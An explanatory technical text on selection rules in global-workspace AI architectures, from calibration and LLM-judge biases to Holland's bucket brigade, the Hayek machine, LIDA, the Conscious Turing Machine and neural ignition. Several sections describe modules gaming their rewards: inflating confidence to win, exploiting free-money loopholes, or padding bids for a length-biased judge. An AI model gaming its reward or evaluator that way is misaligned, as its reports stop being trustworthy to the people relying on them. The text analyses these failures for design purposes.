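Suppose module B had reported a confidence of 0.50 instead of 0.70, while still being right 80% of the time. The system has learned to correct A's confidence to 0.60, but it has no record for B, so it uses B's 0.50 uncorrected. A wins every contest between them. Because B's bids go unchecked, the system never collects the evidence that B is the better module.

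One remedy is to check a random sample of the losing bids. If the system checks one in 20, it collects about 50 results for B in 1,000 cycles. With a true rate of 80%, the estimate would usually fall between about 69% and 91%, which is easily enough to show that 0.50 is too low. The drawback is that the system must run extra checks on entries it did not use.

Sometimes a bid can't be checked, however much effort goes into it. If the engineer undoes the release and restarts the database at the same moment, no one can tell from the server's recovery which step fixed it. A bid might also propose a repair because it will make the software easier to maintain in five years, but the system has to score the bid today.

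### A language model as judge

When no outcome will arrive in time, a designer can have a separate language model rate the bids, as the critic does in a design called Global Workspace Agents. This removes one source of bias, because modules no longer score their own bids. The model can also consider how much a bid would help, not just how likely it is to be right. But its ratings are still judgments, and they can depend on features of a bid that are unrelated to its value.

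The best-known biases are that a judge may favour a bid because it comes first or last in the prompt, because it is longer, or because the same model wrote it. Each bias needs a separate test, and its strength depends on the model, the instructions and the task, so a figure from one system is a poor guide to another.

Position bias is the easiest to test for. The designer shows the judge the same two bids in both orders. If the judge picks the resource monitor's bid in one order and the change tracker's in the other, the order has decided the result. If this happens with 30 of 100 pairs, a system that compares each pair only once would settle 30 of its 100 contests by the order in which the bids happened to arrive. The system can compare each pair in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie, but doing this for every pair among *n* bids takes *n*(*n* − 1) calls, which is 12 for four bids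 and 380 for twenty. Rating each bid on its own takes only *n* calls and avoids the order problem, but the judge may give several bids the same mark and leave the contest undecided.

The designer can test for length bias by padding a bid with sentences that add no information and checking whether its rating goes up. Typed entries with short fields limit the problem by leaving little room for padding.

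A judge's preference for bids from agents built on its own model is harder to establish, because those bids may simply be better. The designer needs tasks with known answers, so that she can compare how often the judge prefers each agent's bids with how often those bids are right. A gap between the two is evidence of bias. This bias matters most when only some agents share the judge's model. If all of them do, no agent gains an unfair advantage, but the judge may miss mistakes it would have made itself.

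### How scores inflate

Rewards can turn these accidental scoring errors into systematic ones. Suppose a designer trains modules by rewarding each one whenever its bid wins, whether or not the bid was right. Reporting higher confidence never reduces a module's chance of winning and usually increases it, so training pushes every module towards reporting 1.0. Once they all do, the scores carry no information, and choosing by score is no better than choosing at random.

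Bids can come to overstate confidence without any intention to deceive, or even any training of the model. A team might try two versions of the resource monitor's instructions, asking it to list its doubts in one and to give firm conclusions in the other. If the team keeps the version whose bids win access to the workspace more often, it has selected for inflated confidence. If a language model judges the bids, the same process selects for whatever the judge overrates, such as length.

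Adding a Brier penalty reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it as long as winning still earns a reward. Suppose a module receives *W* for each win, its chance of winning equals its reported confidence *f*, and it pays a penalty of *k* times its Brier score. Its expected reward is then

*Wf* − *k*[(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)]

which is highest at *f* = *q* + *W*/(2*k*). With *W* = 1 and *k* = 5, every module overstates its confidence by 0.1. The ranking survives if all modules inflate by the same amount, but only up to the ceiling. A module that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time would both report 1.0. A stronger penalty shrinks the error, provided that the system can observe the outcomes. Where it can't, there is nothing to base the penalty on.

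### Bids with a price

Another response to inflation is to deduct a module's winning bids from a balance it needs for later bids. The computer scientist John Holland built classifier systems, in which simple rules bid to post messages on a shared board. Each rule has a balance, called its strength, and bids part of it when the messages already on the board satisfy the rule's condition. In the bucket brigade scheme that Holland (1985) describes, a winning rule posts its message and gives the strength it bid to the rules whose messages it used. It regains strength if other rules then use its message, or if the environment provides a reward while it is active.

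A simplified example shows how the payments spread a reward. Three rules always act one after another. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. The third rule's action earns a reward of 100 from the environment, and the first rule's payment leaves the system.

| | First rule | Second rule | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After run 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
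| After run 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| After run 3 | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |

The reward moves back one rule per run, reaching the third rule in the first run and the first rule in the third run. If the runs continue, all three strengths approach 1,000 and all three bids approach 100, the reward at the end of the sequence. The bids become estimates of future gain, although no programmer set them and the first rule never receives a reward from the environment. As Holland points out, a rule is likely to be profitable only if the rules that use its messages are profitable too.

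Wilson found in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered* that competition by bids did not improve performance, though he used a simplified classifier system and warned that the standard one might behave differently. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) state more broadly that classifier systems never chained rules together to solve interesting problems, and they blame the rules about ownership.

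The Hayek machine auctions control of the whole task to one module at a time. Each module is a small program with its own wealth. In every auction, each module simulates what it would do, estimates the value of the resulting situation, and bids that estimate, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, acts, and then collects any reward from the task and the next winner's bid.

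For example, a module might pay 20 for control, improve the situation and sell control for 26, for a profit of 6. If it had bid 40, it would have lost 14. Inflated bids still win auctions, but they now cost money, and the system removes any module whose wealth falls below its starting capital. A module that bids too low loses the auction to a competitor with a better estimate. Baum's earlier paper, *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, describes the result as a market price that comes to estimate the future reward from using a given module.

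Successful modules also create altered copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits. Once the system has earned its first reward, each new module starts with capital equal to the largest reward so far. This lets it bid what a good position is worth, so older modules cannot exclude it merely by having more capital.

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on puzzles in which a program has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. Starting from random programs, it learned to solve almost all puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods solved puzzles with stacks of at most 8 blocks, although Baum and Durdanovic ran several of those comparisons themselves. Learning was easier when rewards came more often. Baum (1999) reports in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* that a simpler version could solve block puzzles of any size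 efficiently if it received simple features of the puzzle and rewards for partial progress.

### Free riders and counterfeit money

A price keeps bids accurate only if a module can't profit in some easier way. In Holland's scheme, all the rules that are active when a reward arrives share it equally. If four rules share a reward of 100, each receives 25. If a fifth rule also becomes active and its interference cuts the reward to 80, each receives 16. The fifth rule gains 16, while the four useful rules lose 9 each. Baum and Durdanovic call this a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more of it. The Hayek machine prevents this by allowing only one owner at a time, and only the owner can act and collect the reward.

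Money must not appear from nowhere either. When Baum and Durdanovic broke this rule in various ways, their system learned to exploit each source of free money and left the hard problems unsolved. For example, if the seller received 11 for every 10 the buyer paid, two modules could grow rich by selling control back and forth, without moving a block. Losing money too quickly was just as damaging. The machine charges modules a small tax for computing time, and when the tax was too high, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs.

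Charging modules for control also restricts how a designer can set their bids. In a stable chain, each module must, on average, sell control for at least what it paid, so bids must rise as the task gets closer to a reward. A programmer who sets priorities by hand tends to do the opposite, giving the highest number to whatever should run first. Baum and Durdanovic note that many sensible hand-written programs would go bankrupt for this reason.

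Researchers recently rebuilt the Hayek machine with language-model agents in *Economy of Minds*. Each agent has a condition that determines when it may bid. The highest bidder among the eligible agents acts, keeps any reward and pays its bid to the previous winner. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* lists applications in mathematics, finance, scientific research, computer hardware design and the coordination of computing systems.

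These tasks differ in how well the reward can penalise bad bids. A program can check many mathematical answers, so an agent that overbids for a wrong one loses money. The quality of a research idea is harder to check. If the reward comes from a language model that favours length, an agent can accumulate money by writing long bids and then use it to outbid agents with better ideas.

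## How the winner is selected

The selection rule matters even when all the salience scores are accurate, because rules differ in how they treat the second- and third-highest bids.

### Four rules on the same scores

The table shows the result of applying four common rules to the bids from the first cycle of the failing-server example. The last column assumes that the resource monitor and the change tracker bid as a coalition, with their scores added, because a recent change could explain the rise in memory use.

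| Module | Score | Highest score | Threshold of 0.5 | Sampling in proportion to score | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log reader | 0.8 | Wins | Enters | 40% chance | Loses with 0.8 |
| Resource monitor | 0.6 | Loses | Enters | 30% chance | Wins with 1.0 |
| Network monitor | 0.2 | Loses | Stays out | 10% chance | Loses with 0.2 |
| Change tracker | 0.4 | Loses | Stays out | 20% chance | Wins with 1.0 |

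Taking the highest score is the best rule for a single cycle if the designer trusts the scores. Over many cycles it can shut modules out, because a module that always scores 0.6 never enters the workspace while another scores 0.8.

A threshold can let through any number of winners. Here a threshold of 0.5 admits two bids, and a threshold of 0.9 would admit none. A system that uses a threshold therefore needs two more rules, one for cycles with too many winners and one for cycles with none.

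Sampling picks the winner at random, and each bid's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all scores, which is 2.0 here. The log reader still wins more often than any other module, but in 60% of cycles the system broadcasts a lower-scoring bid. A designer might accept this because the scores are uncertain and every module with a score above zero eventually wins.

With coalitions, the result depends on how the system combines scores. Adding 0.6 and 0.4 gives 1.0, which beats the log reader. Averaging them gives 0.5, which loses. If the scores were independent probabilities that each bid is right, the chance that at least one of the two is right would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, which also loses. Addition also counts the same evidence twice when two modules report the same error message. A designer can guard against this by using provenance to identify bids that rest on the same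 evidence and count them only once.

### When to hold the competition

These rules assume that all bids are ready at the same moment. In LIDA, an architecture for software agents that Stan Franklin and colleagues developed at the University of Memphis, modules run at their own pace and bids arrive at irregular times. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes many small specialised programs, called codelets, that form coalitions to compete for the workspace. *Mind According to LIDA* calls the broadcast the only almost global process in a system that otherwise works locally.

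LIDA therefore needs a rule for when to choose as well as one for what to choose. Any of four triggers can start a broadcast:

1. One coalition's score rises above a threshold.
2. The combined score of all waiting coalitions rises above a second, higher threshold.
3. No new coalition has arrived for a set time.
4. No broadcast has taken place for a set time.

When a trigger fires, the coalition with the highest score wins. Suppose the individual threshold is 0.7 and the combined threshold is 1.0. In the server example, the log reader's bid of 0.8 starts a broadcast as soon as it arrives. If the log reader were switched off, no bid would reach 0.7, but the other three would total 1.2. That exceeds the combined threshold, so a broadcast would start and the resource monitor would win with 0.6. If the resource monitor were off too, the remaining bids would total only 0.6, and the system would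 wait for one of the two timers.

Lowering the individual threshold makes broadcasts start sooner but can let a weaker bid win. At 0.5, the resource monitor's bid would start a broadcast if it arrived first, and the better bid from the log reader would come too late. At 0.95, almost every broadcast would wait for another trigger. When Franklin's group tested each of the four triggers alone in a simulated world, the individual threshold worked best. That result may not carry over to language-model agents, whose bids can arrive half a minute apart.

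### The Conscious Turing Machine

A controller that compares all the scores becomes a bottleneck when there are millions of modules. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (Blum and Blum, 2020) describes the Conscious Turing Machine, which has no such controller. The machine is a mathematical version of Baars's theory and is named after Alan Turing's model of a computer.

Each module submits a chunk at every tick of a shared clock. A chunk has six parts:

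- the address of the module that produced it
- the time of submission
- the gist, which is the content itself and takes up roughly as much space as two lines of English
- the weight, a positive or negative number whose size estimates how important it is to broadcast the gist, and whose sign marks the gist as good or bad news
- the intensity, which starts as the size of the weight without its sign
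- the mood, which starts as the weight with its sign

Each chunk's address gives basic information about its origin. A module with nothing to contribute submits an empty chunk with a weight of zero.

The chunks compete in a binary tree, which works like a knockout tournament. Each module occupies one leaf. At every node above, a small circuit compares two chunks and passes one up. The chunk that reaches the top enters the workspace, which holds exactly one chunk, and the machine broadcasts it to all modules in a single tick. A tree for ten million modules needs 24 levels, so a competition takes 24 ticks, while a controller that read one score per tick would need ten million ticks. A new competition starts at every tick, so after the initial delay the machine produces a winner at every tick.

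To choose between two chunks, a node calculates a score *f* for each, which in the simplest version is the chunk's intensity. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the node moves the first chunk up with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*) and otherwise moves the second. If both scores are zero, each chunk has an even chance. The chosen chunk keeps its address, gist and weight, but the node replaces its intensity and mood with the sums for both chunks.

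This addition makes the tournament fair. Suppose four chunks have scores of 6, 1, 2 and 1, and the tree pairs the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The winner of the first pair enters the final with a score of 7, and the winner of the second enters with 3.

| Chunk | Score | Chance in the first match | Chance in the final | Chance of winning overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6/7 | 7/10 | 0.60 |
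| B | 1 | 1/7 | 7/10 | 0.10 |
| C | 2 | 2/3 | 3/10 | 0.20 |
| D | 1 | 1/3 | 3/10 | 0.10 |

Every chunk's overall chance equals its own score divided by the total of 10. Blum and Blum state this as a theorem and call the proof self-evident from an example of the same kind. The general argument is short. Let *f* be a chunk's score, and let *S*₁, *S*₂, …, *S*ₕ be the total scores below each node on its path to the top. A node always passes up the same total, whichever chunk wins there, so these totals are fixed before any coin is flipped. The coin flips are independent, so the chunk wins all its matches with probability

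(*f*/*S*₁) × (*S*₁/*S*₂) × … × (*S*ₕ₋₁/*S*ₕ) = *f*/*S*ₕ

Each total cancels against the next one, and *S*ₕ is the sum of all the scores in the competition. The result does not depend on the chunk's position in the tree.

The position does matter if each node passes up only the winner's own score. Paired with a 1, chunk A wins its first match with probability 6/7. In the final it meets the 2 with probability 2/3 and the other 1 with probability 1/3, so its overall chance is

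6/7 × (2/3 × 6/8 + 1/3 × 6/7) = 0.673

If chunk A is paired with the 2 instead, it wins the first match with probability 6/8 and then always meets a 1, so its chance of winning overall is 6/8 × 6/7 = 0.643. A module's influence could therefore depend on where a designer happened to attach it. Both figures are also above 0.60, so this version gives the strongest chunk more than its share.

The sums cause a different problem if the nodes pick the higher score instead of flipping a coin. In Blum and Blum's example, with scores of 3, 3, 1 and 4, the first pair sends up a total of 6 and the second a total of 5, so one of the 3s wins and the 4 loses. Swapping the second and third chunks makes the 4 win. Nodes should send up the winner's own score if the highest score must always win, and the sum if each chunk's chance of winning should be proportional to its score. *A Theory of Consciousness from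 a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), a later account of the machine, treats the version with coin flips as the right one.

The theorem requires an additive score: the score of the combined chunk must equal the sum of the two scores below it. Intensity meets this condition. The size of the mood does not, because moods of +3 and −3 cancel to zero when combined. A weighted mixture, intensity plus *c* times mood with *c* between −1 and 1, is additive, and *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) uses a formula of this kind. In a diagnostic system with *c* = ½, good news of weight +4 scores 6 and a warning of weight −4 scores 2, so the warning has only a third of the chance although it has the same intensity. Setting *c* to 0 removes this bias.

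### From the tree to a working system

*CTM-AI* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, including both Blums, 2026) describes a working version of this machine that uses language models and other tools as modules. Fewer than ten modules are usually active at once, so the system needs no tree and draws the winner directly from a list.

Each module rates its own chunk for relevance, confidence and unexpectedness. The score is the sum of the three ratings, with unexpectedness multiplied by 0.2 so that surprising chunks don't crowd out reliable ones. The system then samples a winner by softmax, so each chunk's chance of winning is proportional to e^(*s*/*β*), where *s* is its score and *β* is a setting called the temperature.

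Softmax gives different chances from the tree because it depends on the differences between scores instead of their ratios. With the scores from the server example, the log reader would win 87% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 33% at a temperature of 1, compared with 40% under proportional sampling. By setting the temperature, a designer can choose anything from nearly always taking the highest score to ignoring the scores, but a module's chance of winning is no longer guaranteed to be proportional to its score.

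If the winning chunk's score exceeds a threshold, CTM-AI stops and returns that chunk as its answer. Otherwise, it broadcasts the chunk and starts another cycle. A module that overstates its confidence is therefore more likely to win, and its win is more likely to end the process before the other modules can respond. Yu and colleagues report gains of more than 10 percentage points on tests of tool use and web tasks. The comparison covers the whole design, including direct links between modules, so these gains can't be credited to the selection rule.

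### Inflated winners

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, even if every module's scores are right on average. Suppose ten bids all have a true value of 0.5, and each score has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The bid with the largest positive error wins, and its score is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, or about 0.65. With 100 equally good bids, the winning score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too high, or about 0.75.

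When bids are noisy, adding modules without raising the threshold makes the system broadcast more mediocre bids, even if no module gets worse. A single bid with a true value of 0.5 would pass a threshold of 0.7 in about 2% of cycles. With ten such bids, at least one passes in 21% of cycles, and with 100, at least one passes in 90%.

Noisy modules also win too often. When only two equally good modules compete, the noisier one has no advantage because it is as likely to score too low as too high. But the winner of a larger group usually has an unusually high score, and noisier modules produce those more often. If ten bids are equally good, and nine modules have errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 while the tenth has errors of 0.2, the tenth wins about 36% of the time.

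One remedy is to pull each score towards the average, and to pull harder on scores from noisy modules. Suppose true values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best estimate of a bid's true value is then

0.5 + *r* × (score − 0.5)

where *r* is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the module's errors. For a module whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, *r* is 0.5, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.60. For a module with errors of 0.2, *r* is only 0.2, and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.56. The steadier module now wins.

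The system can estimate part of a module's noise by having it score the same bid several times. This doesn't reveal whether the module is consistently too confident, which requires calibration against outcomes. The system can also score the winner again before broadcasting it, and drop the bid if the second score falls below the threshold. A fresh, independent score avoids the inflation that comes from choosing the winner by its first score. This check takes one extra evaluation per cycle.

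### Starvation

A module starves when it keeps bidding but never wins. Under the highest-score rule, this can continue indefinitely. Blum and Blum prefer coin flips partly for this reason. Chunks about context and background tend to have low scores, so they often never win in the version of their machine that doesn't use chance.

Sampling prevents permanent exclusion, but a module can still wait a long time to win. A module with a 2% chance of winning each cycle has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of not winning in 50 cycles. It needs 149 cycles to have a 95% chance of winning at least once. If each cycle includes a language model call and takes 30 seconds, that is about an hour and a quarter, which is too long if the module has the information needed to fix an outage.

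Ageing gives a firmer guarantee. The system adds a small bonus to a bid's score for every cycle it has lost and removes the bonus once the bid wins. With a bonus of 0.02 per cycle, the network monitor's bid of 0.2 would pass a rival's steady 0.8 after just over 30 cycles, or somewhat later if other losing bids have aged too. Alternatively, the system can reserve every tenth cycle for the module that has waited longest. With 20 modules, each then gets a turn within 200 cycles.

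Both methods give workspace time to low-scoring bids, which will often be unimportant. Less time is wasted if modules can submit an empty bid when they have nothing new, as in the Conscious Turing Machine, and if empty bids earn no bonus. LIDA's timers don't help low-scoring bids, because they ensure that the system broadcasts something but the highest score still wins when they fire.

### Dithering

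When two bids are nearly equal, small changes in their scores can make the system switch back and forth between them. Pattie Maes, Toby Tyrrell and other researchers who design the behaviour of robots and simulated animals have studied this as part of the problem of action selection. An animal that is equally hungry and thirsty, for example, will do badly if it keeps turning from food to water and back before reaching either.

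Suppose one agent in the server example proposes to undo the release and another proposes to raise the limit on database connections. Both bids have the same true value, so random scoring errors decide which one wins each cycle. Each repair takes five cycles in a row, and an interrupted repair has to start again. The system needs 31 cycles on average to finish one of them. Sampling has the same effect even without scoring errors, because it draws a new winner every cycle.

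The usual remedy is to replace the current winner only when a rival's score exceeds its score by a set margin. If each score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the margin is 0.1, the chance of a switch between equal bids falls from 50% to about 8% per cycle, and the average time to finish a repair drops from 31 cycles to about 6.

A margin also delays justified switches. If the rival's true value is 0.08 higher, it has a 39% chance of taking over in each cycle, compared with 87% without a margin. The right margin depends on how much work a switch wastes. If scores are in minutes saved, as in the earlier calculation for the server, and a switch wastes four minutes of work, the rival's score should exceed the remaining value of the current plan by at least four minutes.

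A cooldown can also stop rapid switching. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) proposes one for external services that alternate between working and failing. After a failure, the system avoids the service for a set period and then sends it a single test request. If the request succeeds, the service gradually regains its normal priority over several successful calls. Bholani presents this as a design for real deployments but did not test it.

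Ageing, the remedy for starvation, makes it harder for the current winner to stay, while a margin, the remedy for dithering, makes it easier. A designer can reconcile the two by applying the ageing bonus only after the current action finishes or reaches a point where stopping would do little harm. An urgent warning still needs a way to interrupt the action before then.

### Cognibit, where winners gain weight

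The social app described in *Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these rules. It gives each user a "digital twin", played by a language model, which talks to other users' twins to estimate whether two people would get on. The app builds on CogniPair, the system rated "strong" on all six workspace markers. Five modules, for emotion, memory, planning, social norms and goals, compete to shape what a twin says next.

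The appendices describe the salience score in three ways that do not agree. One is a weighted sum of novelty (0.3), relevance (0.3), urgency (0.2) and emotional intensity (0.2). Another gives each module its own formula, such as 0.2 + 0.8 × emotional intensity for the emotion module. The third appears in the step-by-step algorithm for the cycle, which starts from the module's confidence multiplied by its weight. The algorithm then applies these increases:

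- × 1.5 if the context matches the module's speciality
- × 1.2 if the output matches the previous broadcast
- up to × 1.4 if the twin's emotional arousal is high

A bid needs a score of 0.7 to enter the workspace. Suppose the social norms module, whose starting weight is 0.5, has a confidence of 0.8. Its score is 0.40, and a social context raises it to 0.60, which is still below the threshold. If the same content won the previous cycle, a bonus raises the score to 0.72 and the bid enters again. The bonus works like a margin against dithering, but in this case it also lifts the bid over the threshold. The first of the three descriptions includes a penalty for repetition, which would have the opposite effect.

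At the starting weights, no bid in this algorithm can reach 0.7 without one of the increases, because the highest weight is 0.6 and confidence cannot exceed 1. Ye and colleagues explain elsewhere that the system rescales the scores first, so a raw score of about 0.3 can be enough. The published algorithm omits this step, so a system rebuilt from it would let far fewer bids into the workspace.

The descriptions also differ on when coalitions form. In one, the system looks for a coalition among the top three bids only if no single bid reaches 0.7. In the other, it tries to group similar bids before it applies the threshold, so a coalition can defeat a bid that would qualify on its own. Suppose one bid scores 0.75 and two similar bids score 0.5 each. The first procedure broadcasts the single bid, but under the second, the pair could win with 1.0 if the system adds their scores.

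If no bid or coalition reaches 0.7, Cognibit broadcasts nothing. It keeps the bids in a separate buffer and blends them into the twin's output in proportion to their scores. This reduces starvation, since a module that never wins can still affect what the twin says. But the other modules don't receive its content, so they can't build on it.

After each broadcast, the algorithm multiplies the winning module's weight by 1.02, up to a limit of 2.0. In another passage, the increase depends on whether the broadcast led to coherent behaviour. Neither version requires the winning bid to have been better than the losing ones. In the algorithm, losing modules keep their weights, so an early lead grows. If each win brings the full increase, the planning module needs 61 wins to go from 0.6 to the limit. At that weight, it scores 0.7 with a confidence of 0.35, while the emotion module, if it is still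 at its starting weight of 0.5, scores 0.5 even at full confidence. Similar feedback can cause learned routing in neural networks to collapse onto a few modules.

Ye and colleagues say the limit prevents any module from dominating permanently. It stops the weight from growing, but it doesn't help a module that has already fallen behind and can't win often enough to catch up.

Blum and Blum's learning rule avoids this feedback because it doesn't reward winning. If the broadcast was right, no module changes its weights. If it was wrong, each module whose bid was wrong multiplies its future weights by 1/2, and each module whose bid was right multiplies them by 3/2, so a module can gain influence from a bid that lost.

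The rule has two weaknesses. Blum and Blum chose the factors so that equal numbers of increases and decreases would leave the average weight unchanged. But one increase and one decrease leave a single module with 3/4 of its original weight, and ten of each leave it with about 6%. Factors of 3/2 and 2/3 would cancel exactly. Each module itself also determines whether it was wrong, so a module that interprets the feedback incorrectly can keep too much influence.

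### Competition without a broadcast

Some systems use only the competition part of a workspace. Bholani's router manages the external tools that a language-model agent calls, such as payment and email services. Several small programs monitor each request in parallel. One classifies what the user wants, another looks for signs of risk, and others check whether the tools are working. Each program produces a priority score, and the router selects the highest.

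The winning signal goes to a component called the orchestrator, which decides what to do next. If a tool has failed, the orchestrator marks it as unavailable and uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to find a route through the remaining tools. It calls a language model only when no route is left. In Bholani's 19 test scenarios, this system was as accurate as ReAct, a method in which a language model reasons before every action, but it needed only 9 model calls, compared with 123 for ReAct.

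According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, a workspace like LIDA's needs scarcity, competition, a winner, broad availability of the winning content, and learning from what gets in, in addition to a channel for messages. The router has competition and a winner, but the monitors do not receive the winning signal, so none of them can use it to reinterpret its own data the way the change tracker did in the server example. This matters little for routine rerouting, because the orchestrator already has a response for each kind of signal.

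The lack of a broadcast matters more when two signals are both important. Bholani's example is a request for a $15,000 refund that arrives while the payment service Stripe is down. The intent classifier scores 0.90, the risk detector 0.95 and the tool monitor 0.99. In the main text, the risk detector outbids the intent classifier, so the orchestrator escalates the request. In the diagram's caption, the tool monitor wins, so the orchestrator looks for a route around Stripe. The caption is correct under the highest-score rule, and the risk warning loses by 0.04. Unless the router repeats the competition before it pays, it could send a suspicious refund through another payment service. A safer design would let the risk detector block the payment regardless of the other scores.

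## What happens after a broadcast

After a global workspace selects a winning entry, it broadcasts that entry to the other modules, and their responses become the bids in the next cycle. Bholani's router, by contrast, stops once it has selected a winner.

### Push and pull

Modules can get entries from a shared store by pull or by push. With pull, each module repeatedly checks the store for new entries. With push, the system delivers each new entry to every module, and the delivery triggers the module to run. Suppose 20 modules each check the store once a second and a new entry appears every 30 seconds. They make 600 checks for each entry, and a module finds the entry half a second late on average. Push needs only 20 deliveries per entry and removes that delay.

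In *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, Shang (2026) distinguishes a blackboard from a global workspace by how entries reach the modules. Shang describes a blackboard as a passive store that agents have to poll, so they cannot start or interrupt a task on their own. That description fits a shared file better than it fits Hearsay-II, which already pushed entries, but only to modules that had registered an interest in them. A global workspace pushes every winning entry to every module.

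Broadcasting takes a lot of computation when the modules are language models, because each model has to read an entry to judge whether it matters. Suppose an entry takes 200 tokens and each module's instructions take another 1,000. A broadcast to 20 modules then uses 24,000 input tokens. If only two modules have anything useful to add, the other 18 account for 21,600 of those tokens.

A designer can put a filter that takes little compute, such as a keyword search, in front of each agent, but then once again has to guess which entries will matter. In the failing-server example, a filter that passed only entries containing the word "release" would have stopped the change tracker from seeing the report of database timeouts.

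### Each winner shapes the next competition

*A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (Shanahan, 2006) describes a robot controller in which one broadcast leads to the next. The controller has almost 40,000 simulated neurons. The robot, also simulated, faces a green cylinder, with a red one out of view to its right and a blue one out of view to its left. A training script has taught the controller what each turn would bring into view, and that red is bad and blue is good.

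One module recommends turning right and another recommends turning left. Turning right has the higher salience score, so a purely reactive robot would turn right immediately. In this system, a veto blocks each action until that action's score passes a threshold, which gives the workspace time to simulate the consequences.

| Update | Content of the workspace | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Green cylinder (seen) | The broadcast evokes two expected views, red after a right turn and blue after a left turn |
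| 8 | Red cylinder (imagined) | The score for turning right falls until turning left leads |
| 16 | Green cylinder (reloaded) | The broadcast evokes the two expected views again |
| 20 | Blue cylinder (imagined) | The score for turning left rises, and the robot turns left at update 23 |

The robot had not seen the red or blue cylinder before it chose. A representation of each cylinder entered the workspace because a broadcast had evoked it and it had won the next competition. The episode took about 17 seconds on a 2005 desktop computer.

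Shanahan also measured how many neurons changed state from one update to the next, in a run without camera input. Stable periods alternated with short bursts of change in which new content replaced the old. During the stable periods, other areas held patterns similar to the one in the workspace, so the broadcast had reached them. An area with no stored pattern close to the broadcast went quiet, which lets a module ignore an entry with little computation.

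The controller follows only one chain of associations at a time and, as Shanahan acknowledges, leaves large parts of the space of possible plans unexplored. A conventional planning program would search that space more completely.

### Ignition

In an ordinary program, an entry is either in the store or not. Neurons have no built-in equivalent, so the neuronal version of the theory has to explain how a content either enters the workspace completely or stays out. The proposed mechanism is recurrent amplification, in which active neurons excite others that excite them in return.

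A simple equation shows how this feedback can create a threshold. Let *x* be the active fraction of a group of neurons, and let each round of mutual excitation change it to 3*x*² − 2*x*³. If *x* starts at 0.45, it falls to 0.26 after four rounds and 0.02 after seven. If it starts at 0.55, it rises to 0.74 and 0.98 over the same rounds. The threshold is 0.5, so two similar starting values on either side of it end up near opposite extremes.

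Dehaene and Changeux (2005) simulated a network with several levels in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*. Every stimulus, however brief, produced a short pulse in the two areas nearest the input. Only stimuli that lasted longer than a threshold spread to the higher areas. There, signals travelling up and back down the network sustained each other long after the first pulse would have faded. The active neurons all represented one object and inhibited the neurons that represented its competitors, which keeps two contents from igniting at once.

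Recordings of human brain activity fit this account. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, a 2021 study of hearing, found that brain activity split into two outcomes, as it should if ignition either succeeds or fails. Earlier tests had mostly used images that appeared abruptly, which might have caused the abrupt response. The 2021 study used a simpler stimulus and still found the split. However, an abrupt response doesn't show where in the brain the amplification happens, because, as Dehaene and Changeux concede, such jumps can arise at any stage of perception, including in the retina.

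All-or-none entry prevents half of the modules from working on one content while the rest work on another. But a signal just below the threshold has no effect outside its own module, even if it would have been decisive when combined with information from another module.

### A workspace made of loops

Connor and Shanahan (2010), in *A computational model of a global neuronal workspace with stochastic connections*, built a workspace that holds content by circulating it. The workspace has 1,600 neurons, 1,280 excitatory and 320 inhibitory. A program randomly wires the excitatory neurons into closed loops of about five neurons that are far apart. A signal takes 5 or 6 milliseconds to travel each link, so it completes a loop in roughly 25 to 30 milliseconds and can keep circulating.

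The modules are three groups of 2,048 neurons that can reach each other only through the workspace. Each module connects to one stretch of the workspace, and in the published trials the two competing modules share a stretch. Because every loop passes through distant parts of the workspace, a pattern that enters at one stretch soon appears at the other. Each excitatory neuron belongs to only one loop, which keeps patterns from blurring into each other. A content is a set of 37 active loops out of about 256.

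The inhibitory neurons sample activity throughout the workspace and suppress loops at random, more strongly as total activity rises. A new pattern therefore increases inhibition across the workspace, including inhibition of the old pattern.

Connor and Shanahan found that connection strengths have to fall in a narrow range. If the excitatory links are too weak, a pattern dies out. Too little inhibition lets old and new patterns circulate side by side, and too much prevents any pattern from lasting long enough to be useful. Even with well-chosen settings, two patterns that each arrived as a single pulse often shared the workspace. In other runs one pattern dominated for a while, but which one dominated varied between runs with identical settings.

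A clear winner appeared reliably only when the input was repeated every 10 milliseconds for 160 milliseconds. The repeated pattern then took over from one that was no longer receiving input. Weak traces of the losing patterns remained, so the model switches less completely than the theory predicts. For engineers, this suggests that a module should keep bidding while its evidence lasts, because a single bid may not displace content that is already circulating.

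### The price of holding a content

While the workspace holds one content, others have to wait or disappear. Psychologists have measured both outcomes in people.

In the attentional blink, people watching a rapid stream of items for two targets often miss the second if it follows soon after the first. According to *Good vibrations, bad vibrations*, a review of brain activity during the blink, the effect is strongest when the targets are about 300 milliseconds apart. In the psychological refractory period, two signals that each require a response come close together, and people still respond to the second, but more slowly than if it came alone. If the first signal occupied a central stage for 400 milliseconds and the second arrived 100 milliseconds into that period, the second would wait 300 milliseconds.

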